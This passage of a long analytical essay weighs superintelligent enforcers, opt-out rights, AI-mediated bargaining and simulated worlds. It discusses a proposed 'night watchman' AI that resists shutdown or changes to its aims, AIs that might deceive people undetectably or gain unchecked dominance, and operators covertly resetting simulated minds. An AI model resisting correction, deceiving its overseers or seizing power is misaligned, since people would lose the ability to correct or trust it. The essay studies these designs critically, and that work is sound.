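The night watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure the powers had agreed in advance. Because that procedure needs a consensus of the major powers, no single government could capture the watchman. But this design rules out the uprising that Sparrow regards as the final check on power, and it makes mistakes hard to correct. If ten powers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting a necessary repair, all ten would agree only about 35 per cent of the time. A power that gained from the mistake would probably never agree.

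A lower voting threshold for changing the enforcer's rules would make repairs easier, but also make it easier to abolish the right to leave. Designers could let a modest majority correct technical faults, but require that any change to the exits also have the consent of the communities that had used them.

#### Separate systems that check one another

The essay suggests dividing the watchman by task, with one AI guarding against engineered diseases and another against unsafe AIs. It also suggests separating powers as the American government does, so that one AI proposes an action, another checks that it is within the remit, and a third carries it out. An AI that wrongly decided to close Leila's exit would then need two others to agree.

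Dividing enforcement among three systems slows it down, which could be fatal if a virus had already escaped. An unfamiliar danger might also go unhandled because each system leaves it to the others. And the systems would be poor checks on one another if the same company trained them on the same data, because they might all make the same mistakes.

#### Two national watchmen

If China and the United States couldn't trust a single AI, each could build its own and use it to oversee the other. For an opt-out, a similar division would do the most to keep an AI from judging its own case, because the AI that guarded Leila's exit wouldn't run the society she was leaving.

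The essay doesn't settle what happens when the two watchmen disagree. If China invaded Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one. Two enforcers of similar strength could bring back the danger of war that a single enforcer was meant to end. They could also cooperate in harmful ways, for instance by agreeing to send back each other's emigrants.

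#### An expiry date

Rome sometimes appointed a dictator for up to six months to deal with an emergency. The most famous, Cincinnatus, took office in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. There might be no one who could punish a superintelligence.

If the enforcer did obey its expiry date, its rule would not continue by default, because its supporters would have to make the case for it again. But anyone who wanted to seize power could plan for the day after it ended. Each renewal vote would also put the people it protected at risk. If governments voted every 25 years and each vote had a 95 per cent chance of renewing the protection, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten votes. Voters might also get most of their information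 from the AI whose future they were deciding.

Forethought's nightwatchmen could switch off once galaxies had drifted apart. Forethought thinks the vast majority of people who ever live might live after that point, so only a small fraction would be under surveillance. This is little comfort to someone born before then, who would spend their whole life under surveillance.

### One design or many

Forethought sees a weakness in giving every colony an identical nightwatchman, because a single bug could endanger every colony at once. Using different designs would avoid this, but each added design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

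Suppose each nightwatchman design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If all the colonies share one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that it fails everywhere. If they are split equally among 20 independent designs, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), but each failure would normally affect only a twentieth of the colonies, and the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero. In both cases, an average of 1 per cent of colonies would have a flawed nightwatchman.

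The better choice depends on whether the harm spreads. If a single colony could trigger vacuum decay, one failure would eventually kill everyone within reach, so an 18 per cent chance of at least one flawed design is far worse than a 1 per cent chance. The 20 designs would together be as safe as the single design only if each had a flaw rate of about 1 in 2,000.

Many designs are safer than one if the harm stays where it starts. Suppose the flaw makes a nightwatchman imprison the colony it is guarding. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone becomes a prisoner and nobody is left to help. With 20, it is more likely that some colonies will suffer, but if one design fails, the other nineteen-twentieths of the colonies could protest, take in anyone who escaped, and learn what went wrong. People who leave an idealized-value order because they fear the power of a superintelligence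 should therefore prefer many designs for protecting people's ability to leave, even if they accept a single one for preventing the end of the universe.

The calculation assumes that the designs fail independently. Engineers who trained at the same few companies would probably repeat one another's mistakes, and 20 designs with the same flaw are no better than one. Splitting the testing effort among 20 teams might also leave each design with a flaw rate above 1 per cent. Different designs don't help if the code they all enforce is wrong.

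### Lock-in

Any enforcer strong enough to be useful might be impossible to remove, so later generations might be unable to undo the decision to create one. One reader of the night-watchman essay thinks an AI with a worldwide monopoly on force, control over access to space and enough surveillance to prevent a revolt would be alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another calls the plan mass disempowerment and doubts that an AI could be in charge of the world and still leave people alone.

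The essay argues that the watchman would probably avoid a major lock-in because it only keeps the peace, leaving people to decide how to share out the universe later, when they are wiser and safer. The author concedes that careless wording could lock something in, and compares a rule that named China and the United States to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power. This argument addresses the worry about locking in values better than the worry about locking in power. Even if the watchman never told anyone how to live, no human government could overrule it, perhaps ever.

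Forethought accepts that its own proposal is a lock-in event. It says a code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, while one that is too easy to change would let bad actors rewrite it. It defends the nightwatchmen as close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives it compares them with give up diversity or freedom altogether. It also holds that people shouldn't settle on a final version of the code without careful reflection.

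Leaving space without an enforcer could be just as irreversible. Nobody can recall a probe already on its way to another star at close to the speed of light, so the first people to launch one would be choosing for everyone their descendants might harm. This is a good argument for delaying the launches, but a weaker one for an enforcer on Earth, where governments can still reach one another and could try a limited version first.

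Founders could make the right to leave permanent but let people replace the AI that protects it from time to time, as a country can keep its constitution and change its judges. Yudkowsky would object that even a permanent right settles a moral question for people not yet born. The right would rule out less than most permanent rules, however, because anyone who didn't want to leave could ignore it. Replacing the AI is harder, since somebody has to choose the next one. If the old AI chooses, its errors may pass to its successor. If people choose, they will have to compare candidates that are all cleverer than they are, and they might have to ask the old AI for advice.

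## Could many AI systems do the job without a single enforcer?

A single enforcer is hard to restrain and even harder to replace, so some writers prefer not to have one. They expect many AI systems to settle disputes between people and communities and to keep one another in check. That way, members of an opt-out community would not depend on the goodwill of one AI.

### Bargaining instead of ruling

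The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours could settle any nuisance themselves. In practice bargaining is costly because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and make sure all sides keep to them, so governments impose rules instead. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Each person would have an AI agent that knew their preferences and could make deals with millions of other agents.

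One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck choosing its route. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery company would save $3 by sending the truck down a street with 20 households. Nineteen of them would accept the fumes for 5 cents each, and one, whose child has asthma, asks for $1.50. The total is $2.45, so the company pays and the truck uses the street. If another family has a newborn baby and raises its price to $1, the total becomes $3.40 and the truck takes the longer route. For a neighbour in labour on her way to hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero.

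Communities could bargain in the same way. A monastery might sell a nearby town the right to hold four noisy festivals a year, and no higher authority would have to decide how much noise is too much. Alexander's UniGov, which stops islands from harming one another indirectly, would have less to do.

When a developer needs a whole neighbourhood's consent, one owner might hold out for an absurd sum. Krier would have the owners' agents combine their private minimum prices into a single offer, and might tax owners on the value they claim. Someone who claimed her house was worth 10 million dollars just to block the project would pay tax on 10 million. But payment can't settle some disputes, such as when a Catholic colony regards the abortion clinic in the next town as a place of murder and wouldn't drop its objection for any sum.

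### What Krier leaves to the state

Much of the essay's second half is about what bargaining can't do. Courts have to enforce the contracts, since the truck's owner might refuse to pay. Someone also has to decide which rights people start with. If the law let trucks drive anywhere, the households would have to pay the truck 3 dollars to stay away. On the day when avoiding the fumes was worth 3.40 dollars to them, they would pay and the truck would still go round, but the money would move in the other direction. If the family with the baby couldn't spare its dollar, the others would offer only 2.40 and the truck would come through. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics.

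Krier would also have governments or charities provide agents for people who can't afford them. Because nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen, the state must forbid some acts outright and stop people from committing them. Krier calls such a state a "framework guarantor". It does more than Nozick's minimal state, which would not pay for anyone's agent. Krier's proposal therefore still needs an enforcer, though it gives that enforcer less to decide.

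Krier concedes another difficulty, which economists call the political Coase theorem. A ruler can break any bargain, because nobody above the ruler can enforce it. Krier hopes that public records of deals and automated auditing would discourage this. Honduras's agreement with Próspera was also public, but the Honduran Congress still repealed the law that governed the zone.

### Liberal government in the far future

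Krier writes mostly about disputes within a country. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for markets and democracy even after people and AIs have settled distant planets. They imagine a hierarchy of federations, with weaker requirements at the levels that cover more territory. Some planets would govern themselves with little outside input, and large regions of space would share only the ground rules needed for peaceful relations.

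Goldstein and Salib doubt that a single institution would come to dominate a civilisation with many AI systems. In 2022 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that advanced AI could lock in one set of values indefinitely, but they assumed an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent one. They also see no clear reason why rival groups in a liberal society would agree to create one, since contracts and legislation already let them make lasting deals.

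This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the technology alone leads to domination, but it mainly applies to institutions that people would create by agreement. A government or company that won a race to superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's consent. The great powers in the night-watchman essay do consent, because they fear war more than they fear a dominant AI. And the historical record comes from a world without superintelligence.

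Goldstein and Salib also criticise viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like. In his essay for Forethought, he presents it as an intermediate stage. He formally defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

Goldstein and Salib test this definition with two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. In the other, a liberal society is certain to reach 45 per cent. The seizure of power is worth only 10 per cent on average, but it is the only strategy with a chance of producing a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy MacAskill's view recommends.

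The example counts against anyone who tries to maximise the chance of passing the threshold. MacAskill's definition doesn't commit him to that, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that most of what he wants, such as avoiding war and keeping options open, fits with liberalism. Their question about AI reflection matters more for dissenters: what should happen if a superintelligence thinks about values on humanity's behalf and reaches conclusions that people reject? The liberal answer is to let it argue in public but give it no special power to impose its conclusions. Goldstein and Salib think it might struggle to convince people, though an AI as persuasive as the one that befriended Tomas might succeed.

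### Unequal bargainers

Bargaining between agents favours whoever has the better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 of the company's employees 100 dollars each and an AI agent that bought and sold belongings for them without consulting them during negotiations. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in the market whose deals counted.

The company also ran three parallel markets for comparison, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. The average price was about 20 dollars. The stronger model sold one broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for 38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

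People with the weaker model rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. This is a problem for Krier, who expects customers to identify bad agents quickly and abandon them. The experiment was small and involved colleagues, so it can't show how large the gap would be between strangers who wanted to exploit each other. A colony that rejected advanced AI would be even worse off, since it would have to either use an agent to defend its way of life or bargain without one.

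Better agents might also help people break their contracts. Krier suggests holding payments in escrow and tracking reputations, with courts as the last resort. But a reader commenting on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published his essay, objects that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe the enforcers.

Much stronger AIs might not need to trade with people. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, a problem that AIs and people wouldn't have. But ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything that people can. Goldstein and Salib answer that AIs could still gain by leaving some work to people and doing more valuable work themselves. They admit that this fails if AIs need the same scarce resources that keep people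 alive. For instance, the land that feeds a farming colony could instead hold solar panels to power computers.

Duettmann (2024) has the most confidence in voluntary exchange. *Gaming the Future*, which updates a book by Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, argues that people need not worry whether AIs have good goals, as long as AIs can pursue them only through voluntary cooperation. It concedes that AIs might deceive people in ways nobody could detect. AIs might also cooperate better with one another than with people, because they could inspect one another's code and make binding promises.

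One reader objected that voluntary interaction has done little for orangutans, which take almost no part in human society. People also make systematic mistakes, so a trade they freely accept could leave them worse off. The reader added that detecting which trades are good for people would require solving the key parts of the alignment problem, which relying on voluntary trade was supposed to avoid. If a guardian vetoed the bargains of a dissenter like Tomas because a wiser Tomas would refuse them, it would be applying idealized values to him, but without a guardian he may give away his house.

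### Goods that nobody will pay for alone

Even fair bargains may fail to produce something that nearly everyone wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person cares 1,000 times as much about the simulations, so if they act separately, they all choose simulations. If everyone switched, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and so be 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

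Voluntary contracts may not get owners to contribute to a shared good, because each owner does best if the others contribute and she doesn't. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses. If 90 per cent is enough, each owner may reason that her own signature will probably make no difference. Owners could even modify their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would expect them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely under governments that can tax, and argues against worlds with millions of independent polities and no means of making them contribute.

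This counts against Kukathas's archipelago more than against Goldstein and Salib's federations, which could levy taxes. How much an archipelago would lose depends on what its people want. Forethought notes that people today seem to spend a fixed share of their resources on shared causes however much good the money does, and if that continued, coordination would change nothing. A tax would also fall on dissenters, so a colony that had left to escape the majority's values would be paying to promote them. Forethought accepts that coalitions might fund things other people dislike, such as excessive punishment.

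### Is defence cheaper than attack?

Communities can live side by side without a common protector only if defending one takes fewer resources than conquering or destroying it. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending at high levels of technology, contracts can't protect anyone, and the first aggressor wins, as Yudkowsky feared for independent polises.

Software gives some reason to expect that defence will win. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. If each side finds 10 per cent, about 9 usable flaws are left (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds half, 25 are left, but at 99 per cent only 1 is. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and then the defender, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. The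 calculation assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone uses it.

Duettmann and co-authors hope for computer security that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. They point to seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code has a mathematical proof that it does what its designers specified. But such a proof can't stop someone from tricking the person who holds the password.

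Biology looks worse for the defender, because an attacker needs only one successful pathogen while a defender has to protect everyone. Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) is that technology may eventually put mass destruction within the reach of small groups. Goldstein and Salib use it to argue that leaders may have more to fear from their citizens, and so more reason to make lasting promises to share wealth. Bostrom concluded that safety might require far more preventive policing and global governance. If he is right, a loose federation would need the kind of central power it was meant to avoid.

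The distance between stars probably helps the defender, since an attacker has to send its weapons across light years and even dust can wreck a probe travelling close to the speed of light. But if someone could trigger vacuum decay, nobody knows of any defence against it.

The balance may therefore differ from weapon to weapon, and a single cheap weapon without a defence would make an enforcer necessary. Many AIs can also keep one another in check only while none outgrows the rest. *Gaming the Future* warns that voluntary cooperation could break down if one party became nearly as large as everyone else combined, and that rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to attack first.

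### Leaving without an enforcer

Where communities let people go, AI agents could make leaving much easier. Mira's agent could compare thousands of villages, negotiate her admission and arrange her move, which would make it harder for her current village to underpay her. Before she joined a new village, her agent could get its members to accept Hope and Ludlow's rule about keeping enough resources to leave. There might also be more places to go. *Iterate the Game*, the closing chapter of *Gaming the Future*, quotes a prediction that distant descendants who are free to choose where to go will split into many local economies and cultures.

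Someone whose community refuses to let her go would be in a very different position. Her elders might control the only agent she has, and defences that take few resources would protect them from her rescuers. Bargaining doesn't guarantee her freedom either. Suppose Meliha values leaving at 100 and her community values keeping her at 40. She leaves if she has the right to, and if the community has the right to keep her, she can buy her freedom for between 40 and 100. Both results are efficient in Coase's sense, but if she owns nothing, she can't pay and has to stay.

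Other people could pay for her release, as West Germany did for East German prisoners, but that would reward her captors. Her freedom is also a moral public good. If 1,000 communities each valued it at 1 and a rescue cost 100, its total value to them would be ten times the cost, yet each would prefer that someone else paid.

In a state like Krier's, the police could free her, because he leaves criminal law to the government. On one of Goldstein and Salib's isolated planets, her freedom would depend on whether the federation's ground rules included a right to leave and whether any member was willing and able to enforce it. Even a treaty right may do little without enforcement, as the record of sovereign states shows.

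Communities could make it harder to secretly hold members captive by agreeing, before they built strong defences, to host embassies like those in Alexander's Archipelago. If several rival communities ran each embassy, no single power would control the way out. A community that later expelled its embassy would alert its neighbours that something was wrong, and they could stop trading with it even if its defences kept them out.

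## Would simulated worlds solve the problem, or are they experience machines?

Communities need borders, embassies and treaties partly because they share one planet. Land is limited, smoke drifts across borders, and a person who leaves has to find somewhere that will admit her. A simulated world, meaning a computer-generated world detailed enough for people to live in, could remove many of these limits. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving every person a simulated world of their own.

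### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, divides aligning an AI with humanity into three problems: learning what each person values, combining everyone's values, and building an AI that acts on the combination. He assumes that researchers will solve the first and concentrates on the second, which he suspects is impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. He proposes to avoid combining values by having a superintelligence run a separate simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to suit them. A personal universe needn't be fair or free of pain, so one person might live as a king while another chose a life full of danger.

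People could keep their bodies, which robots would look after while the computer supplied their sensory input, or software copies of their minds could live inside the computer. Software minds would be easier to back up and to restore to an earlier set of memories, but Yampolskiy thinks that people with bodies would be more clearly the same people who chose to enter. People could visit one another's universes. Two people could also share a universe whose rules suited them both, though each would give up some of what they wanted, and he would give them the option to "divorce".

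Yampolskiy wants each universe to follow its owner's extrapolated wishes. Like Roko's ELYSIUM, this doesn't help a dissenter who objects to the extrapolation. A universe could follow what she wants now, but its AI would still have to interpret her requests, just as anyone helping Fred find his diamond has to interpret his. Yampolskiy describes a project that tried to word common wishes so carefully that nothing could go wrong. Its wish for immortality specifies how fast the wisher's body must heal, allows no disabling illness to last more than ten days in a row, and lets the wisher grow younger by saying a set phrase five times. Yampolskiy expects even this could end badly. But mistakes would matter less in a simulation, because the computer could undo many of them.

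### The gaps a simulation closes

Nozick listed four ways real communities fall short of the worlds in his model, and simulations would fix several of them. One is that real communities affect their neighbours. Thousand Nations' *the framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) remarks that "there's no way to dream away externalities", but separate simulations would nearly eliminate them. A town could hold a noisy festival every night without disturbing a monastery, because the two would be in different simulations. Moving would also take little effort or money, and people could find out what another world was like by spending a week in it.

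Space would be plentiful too. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our part of the universe has enough energy to run trillions of simulated universes. A hundred hunter-gatherers could have several hundred square kilometres of simulated forest without taking it from anyone. But people would have to agree on how to divide computing power instead of land.

In the real world, there may also be too few people who want the same kind of community. The miners who wanted a village with a doctor, but couldn't find one willing to live there, could have a simulated doctor. Yampolskiy supposes that such characters would have no experiences, though an enforcer would have to decide whether that was true. If the doctor is conscious, someone has designed a person to want a life that no real doctor would choose, which breaks Nozick's rule against imagining people who are bound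 to stay. If the doctor isn't conscious, it can treat the miners but can't care about them.

The same difficulty is clearer in the case of the three friends who couldn't agree on who should share a flat. With personal universes, Ann could live with a simulated Ben, Ben with a simulated Cat, and Cat with a simulated Ann. Each would experience getting their first choice while living alone.

### Nozick's reasons for refusing

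Nozick considered a similar offer earlier in the same book. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), a passage from chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulated your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the next two years of your life from a large library, forget that you were in the tank, and come out briefly every two years to choose again. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons:

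- We want to write the novel or make the friend, not merely feel as if we had.
- We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- The machine would confine us to a world that people made, and many of us want contact with a deeper reality.

He then imagines better machines. One turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and another produces in the real world any result you would have produced. He thinks these would still leave something out, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

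In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick added that we want other people to share our connection with reality, and that on the machine "you are alone in your particular illusion". He thought a machine that gave everyone the same illusion might be less objectionable, but still objected to it.

Nozick argued against the theory that only experiences matter to how well a person's life goes. An opt-out design doesn't depend on whether that theory is true, because people can reject a simulation for any reason. But if most dissenters share Nozick's reasons, a simulation would not give them what they asked for.

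### Would people plug in?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a list of 28 scholars who thought Nozick's thought experiment refuted the theory. Since 2010, researchers have tested whether people react to it as he expected, and why.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have. In his 2010 study, he asked philosophy students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine, and to choose between staying and waking up. He gave each group a different description of life outside the machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported his results.

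Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original story on first-year marketing and philosophy students. He asked another group what would be best for Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had been much happier there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy inside or outside the machine.

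Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asked American adults about a machine that would give them a more enjoyable life among improved simulations of their loved ones. He told a separate group that their families and friends had already entered their own machines.

| Experiment | Choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
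| De Brigard | Stay or wake up to a life he didn't describe | About 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay or wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | About 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 79 students | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | Choose for Boris, who was happier in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| Rowland | Choose for Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 adults | 10% |
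| Weijers (2019) | Enter a more enjoyable machine or stay in reality | 140 adults | 42% |
| Weijers (2019) | The same, after family and friends have entered machines | 101 adults | 68% |

Neither reality nor pleasure alone explains the choices of De Brigard's students, because some chose not to wake up and Monaco attracted far fewer of them than a love of pleasure would predict. He concluded that people prefer what they are used to, whether or not it is real, and he still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025). When he told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay, compared with 46 per cent when he said nothing about it. But in groups of 24, that difference is only about three students. The Internet Encyclopedia cites the 13 per cent who chose reality in one version as evidence of attachment to the status quo.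 Reality in that version was a prison, so a wish to avoid misery could explain the result just as well.

The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who want to stay may have good reason to, because they would lose their friends and home if they woke up. Weijers's later results support this objection. Many more people chose the machine when their families and friends were gone from reality, even though it offered only simulations of them. Weijers concludes that people care more about continuing their relationships than about living in reality.

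The rise from 16 to 55 per cent in Weijers's earlier study also had several causes. He attributes 16 points to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to having participants choose for a stranger, and 12 to making the machine as familiar to the stranger as reality was (the total is 40 because of rounding). Among the students who refused Nozick's original machine, 34 per cent rejected the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. That counts as a mistake in a thought experiment, but someone offered a real simulation would be right to raise such worries.

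Rowland's and Weijers's results seem to conflict because they asked different questions. Rowland tested whether people value reality at all, and Weijers whether they value it more than a great deal of extra happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that both lives were equally good. He replies that, judging by their explanations, only one of the 73 who chose reality would have given that answer. A better reason for caution is that choosing reality left Boris no worse off in Rowland's version, so even someone who thought reality mattered only slightly would have chosen it.

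Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would enter an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without changing how they perceived the world. People may object less to artificial happiness than to losing touch with their surroundings, though they may also have preferred the pill because it is more familiar than the machine.

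In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that people interested in virtual reality and people who had felt depressed in the past week were among those more likely to enter the machine. He tested many possible influences without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, an opt-out based on simulations might attract people who need help with their present lives more than they need a new one.

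The results suggest that people's choices depend heavily on where they start. A superintelligence that put people into simulations by default would probably keep many who would never have chosen to enter. If it left people outside by default, fewer would enter, but each person who did would leave their friends with less reason to stay behind. Someone who preferred reality might eventually enter because nearly everyone she knew had gone.

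### Alone, together or unaware

People in a simulation can have more or less contact with reality. According to the blog Hands and Cities, how much they have depends on whether there are other conscious people in the simulated world, how mistaken its inhabitants are about that world and the real one, and whether they know they are in a simulation.

#### One person among simulated characters

Suppose Tomas, the lonely widower, chooses a universe of characters he knows are simulated. He can make his own decisions there, which Nozick thought nobody could do in the experience machine, so he really does some of what he seems to do. He can prove a theorem, for example, but he can't comfort a grieving neighbour, because there is nobody there to comfort.

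Tomas also remains a particular sort of person, because he can be patient or lazy. It is harder for him to be courageous, since he knows that the computer can undo any disaster. Nozick's objection about losing contact with a deeper reality applies fully to Tomas, and so does Nozick's later objection about being alone.

#### Many real people in a shared simulation

If a thousand people share a simulation, most of what they do to one another is real. They can make and break promises, teach children, and vote one another out of office. Nozick's first two reasons for refusing the experience machine are therefore much weaker, as is his complaint about being alone. His objection that people could not make contact with a deeper reality still applies, because engineers or an AI would have made the landscape and the laws of nature.

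The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual reality is genuine reality. In his view, a virtual tree is a real object made of data, and it has real effects on the people who see it. People who know they are in a virtual world aren't deceived, and they choose what to do, unlike someone in Nozick's tank. He also doesn't think it matters much that people built the setting, since many of us already live in cities.

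Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman criticised an earlier version of this view in 2019, arguing that virtual objects are fictional. When a child rides a stick as if it were a horse, the stick is real but the horse is make-believe. On their view, the data behind a virtual tree are like the stick, and the tree is like the horse. They can still accept that the people who meet under the tree and their friendships are real.

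The dispute matters less for some communities than for others. Even Chalmers accepts that a virtual kitten isn't a real kitten, though virtual money can be real money. A debating society or a parliament would lose little in a simulation, because it consists mostly of people talking. Leila's farming colony would lose its purpose, because its members wanted to feed themselves without modern technology, but in a simulation their harvest would feed nobody and machines would keep them alive. A pilgrim might feel the same about a simulated Jerusalem, even if it looked exactly like the real one.

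In a shared simulation, Ann and Ben could have breakfast together while each saw the view they wanted through the window, the sea for Ann and mountains for Ben. Whether this would be a happy or sad compromise depends on how much they wanted to look at the same view.

#### People who don't know

People could be unaware of the simulation whether they lived in it alone or with others. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best for people to forget they had entered, to keep them from feeling that nothing outside their own minds was real. Forgetting would strengthen Nozick's objections. Tomas would believe he had comforted his neighbour and take pride in something he hadn't done.

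Chalmers holds that if we have always lived in a simulation, most of our everyday beliefs are still true, because our tables and trees exist as data. But someone who entered a simulation and forgot doing so would still have false beliefs. If Leila remembers growing up with her sister, and thinks the simulated woman opposite her is that sister, she is wrong, even if Chalmers is right about the table between them.

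Forgetting might even end the life of the person who chose it. The Internet Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Christopher Belshaw's worry that an ordinary person who suddenly found herself writing as well as Proust would think it odd. To prevent this, the machine would have to change her memories and self-image a great deal, perhaps so much that she would no longer be the same person. The encyclopedia notes in response that Nozick's story implies that she survives, but the designers of a real simulation couldn't just assume that.

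An adult could agree to enter a simulation and forget the outside world, but a child born there would have no such choice. Nozick asks whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfactions that all depended on deceptions they would never detect, and he thinks few of us would. Such children would also have no effective exit, because they wouldn't know there was an outside world. They might be content, like Fatima, but she could at least learn about other places from a traveller.

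### Who runs the computers

Nozick told his readers to ignore who would service the machines if everyone plugged in. In 1989 he supposed that "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provided them. An opt-out design can't assume a trustworthy operator, because many dissenters would be leaving because they don't trust the superintelligence. In Yampolskiy's proposal, a superintelligence would be the "operating system" of the physical world and divide resources among the simulated universes. He lists this arrangement as a concern and leaves the security of the computers to future work. He thinks the physical world should be easier to secure once most people have left it, but fewer people would then remain outside to notice if the superintelligence abused its power.

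Companies that run virtual worlds already have a small version of this power. In 2006 Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, froze the account of Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, and took his virtual land in a dispute over how he had bought it. He sued, and the company settled. In 2012 the South Korean company NCSoft closed the online game *City of Heroes* despite its players' protests. Players later revived it from a copy of the software that someone had kept. Bragg could go to court and the players could regroup because they lived outside the worlds they had lost.

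#### What a host state can't do

A community inside a simulation would have a host power, as Próspera does, but this host would also control the community's physics, its exits and its members' memories. Honduras could close Próspera within days, but it couldn't make the residents forget the closure. Suppose Leila's colony lives in a simulation, and its adult members vote 300 to 40 to leave. If they are software minds, the operator could restore them all to their state on the previous morning and change the speech that had persuaded them. They might then vote to stay, without knowing that they had voted before.

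The operator could also take the colony's resources unnoticed. If it cut the colony's computing power by 1 per cent a year, after 500 years the colony would have less than 1 per cent of its original share (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066), and a year inside would take about 150 years outside. All clocks and thoughts in the colony would slow down together, so nobody inside would notice without news from outside.

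A host state can't easily watch everyone, but whoever runs a simulation could record everything that happens in it. Yampolskiy calls people's decisions in their universes a "goldmine of valuable data" for improving AI and assessing the people themselves.

Leaving would be the hardest part to guarantee. A refugee who crosses a border can see that she has left, but the operator of a simulated world could respond to a request to leave by simulating the outside world. Yampolskiy proposes a test of whether people can tell a simulation from physical reality. If a simulation passed it, someone who asked to leave and woke up in a clinic couldn't tell whether the clinic was real.

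#### Possible protections

Nozick's 1974 experience machine let people out every two years to choose again. Some people who refused the machine in Weijers's experiment said coming out so often would be depressing, and Nozick left this feature out of his later version. Regular exits would be a valuable safeguard in an opt-out design, because even people who had forgotten entering could reconsider. The safeguard would be reliable only if people outside could confirm that the person had really woken, so relatives or inspectors would need access to the person and the machines.

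In *Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of *Diaspora*, Egan (1997) describes another protection. Once a new mind in Konishi, one of the novel's digital societies, becomes self-aware, it is a citizen, and nobody may alter it without its consent. The founders built this rule into the deepest level of the software, so nobody can break it the way a host state can break a law. But the rule also means that a citizen who goes mad may suffer for ages, too damaged to ask for help or choose death.

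Even in Konishi, the operating system sometimes moves citizens' minds from one part of its memory to another without their noticing, according to a passage a reader posted on BookWyrm. This does them no harm, but it shows how much they depend on the software working as its founders intended. Whoever controlled the hardware might be able to replace the software, and the rule with it. Like a network state, Konishi doesn't depend on a single place. Its computer lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra and has backups around the solar system, and citizens who dislike its charter can move to another society.

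A community could keep its computer somewhere that no outsider could reach, but then nobody could rescue a member whom its leaders mistreated. This danger led Yudkowsky to propose the Sysop. If several rival hosts stored copies of the community, no single host could shut it down, but each could secretly run its copy of Leila's mind. People who kept their bodies would avoid this risk as long as nobody copied their minds, and their relatives could insist on seeing them wake up.
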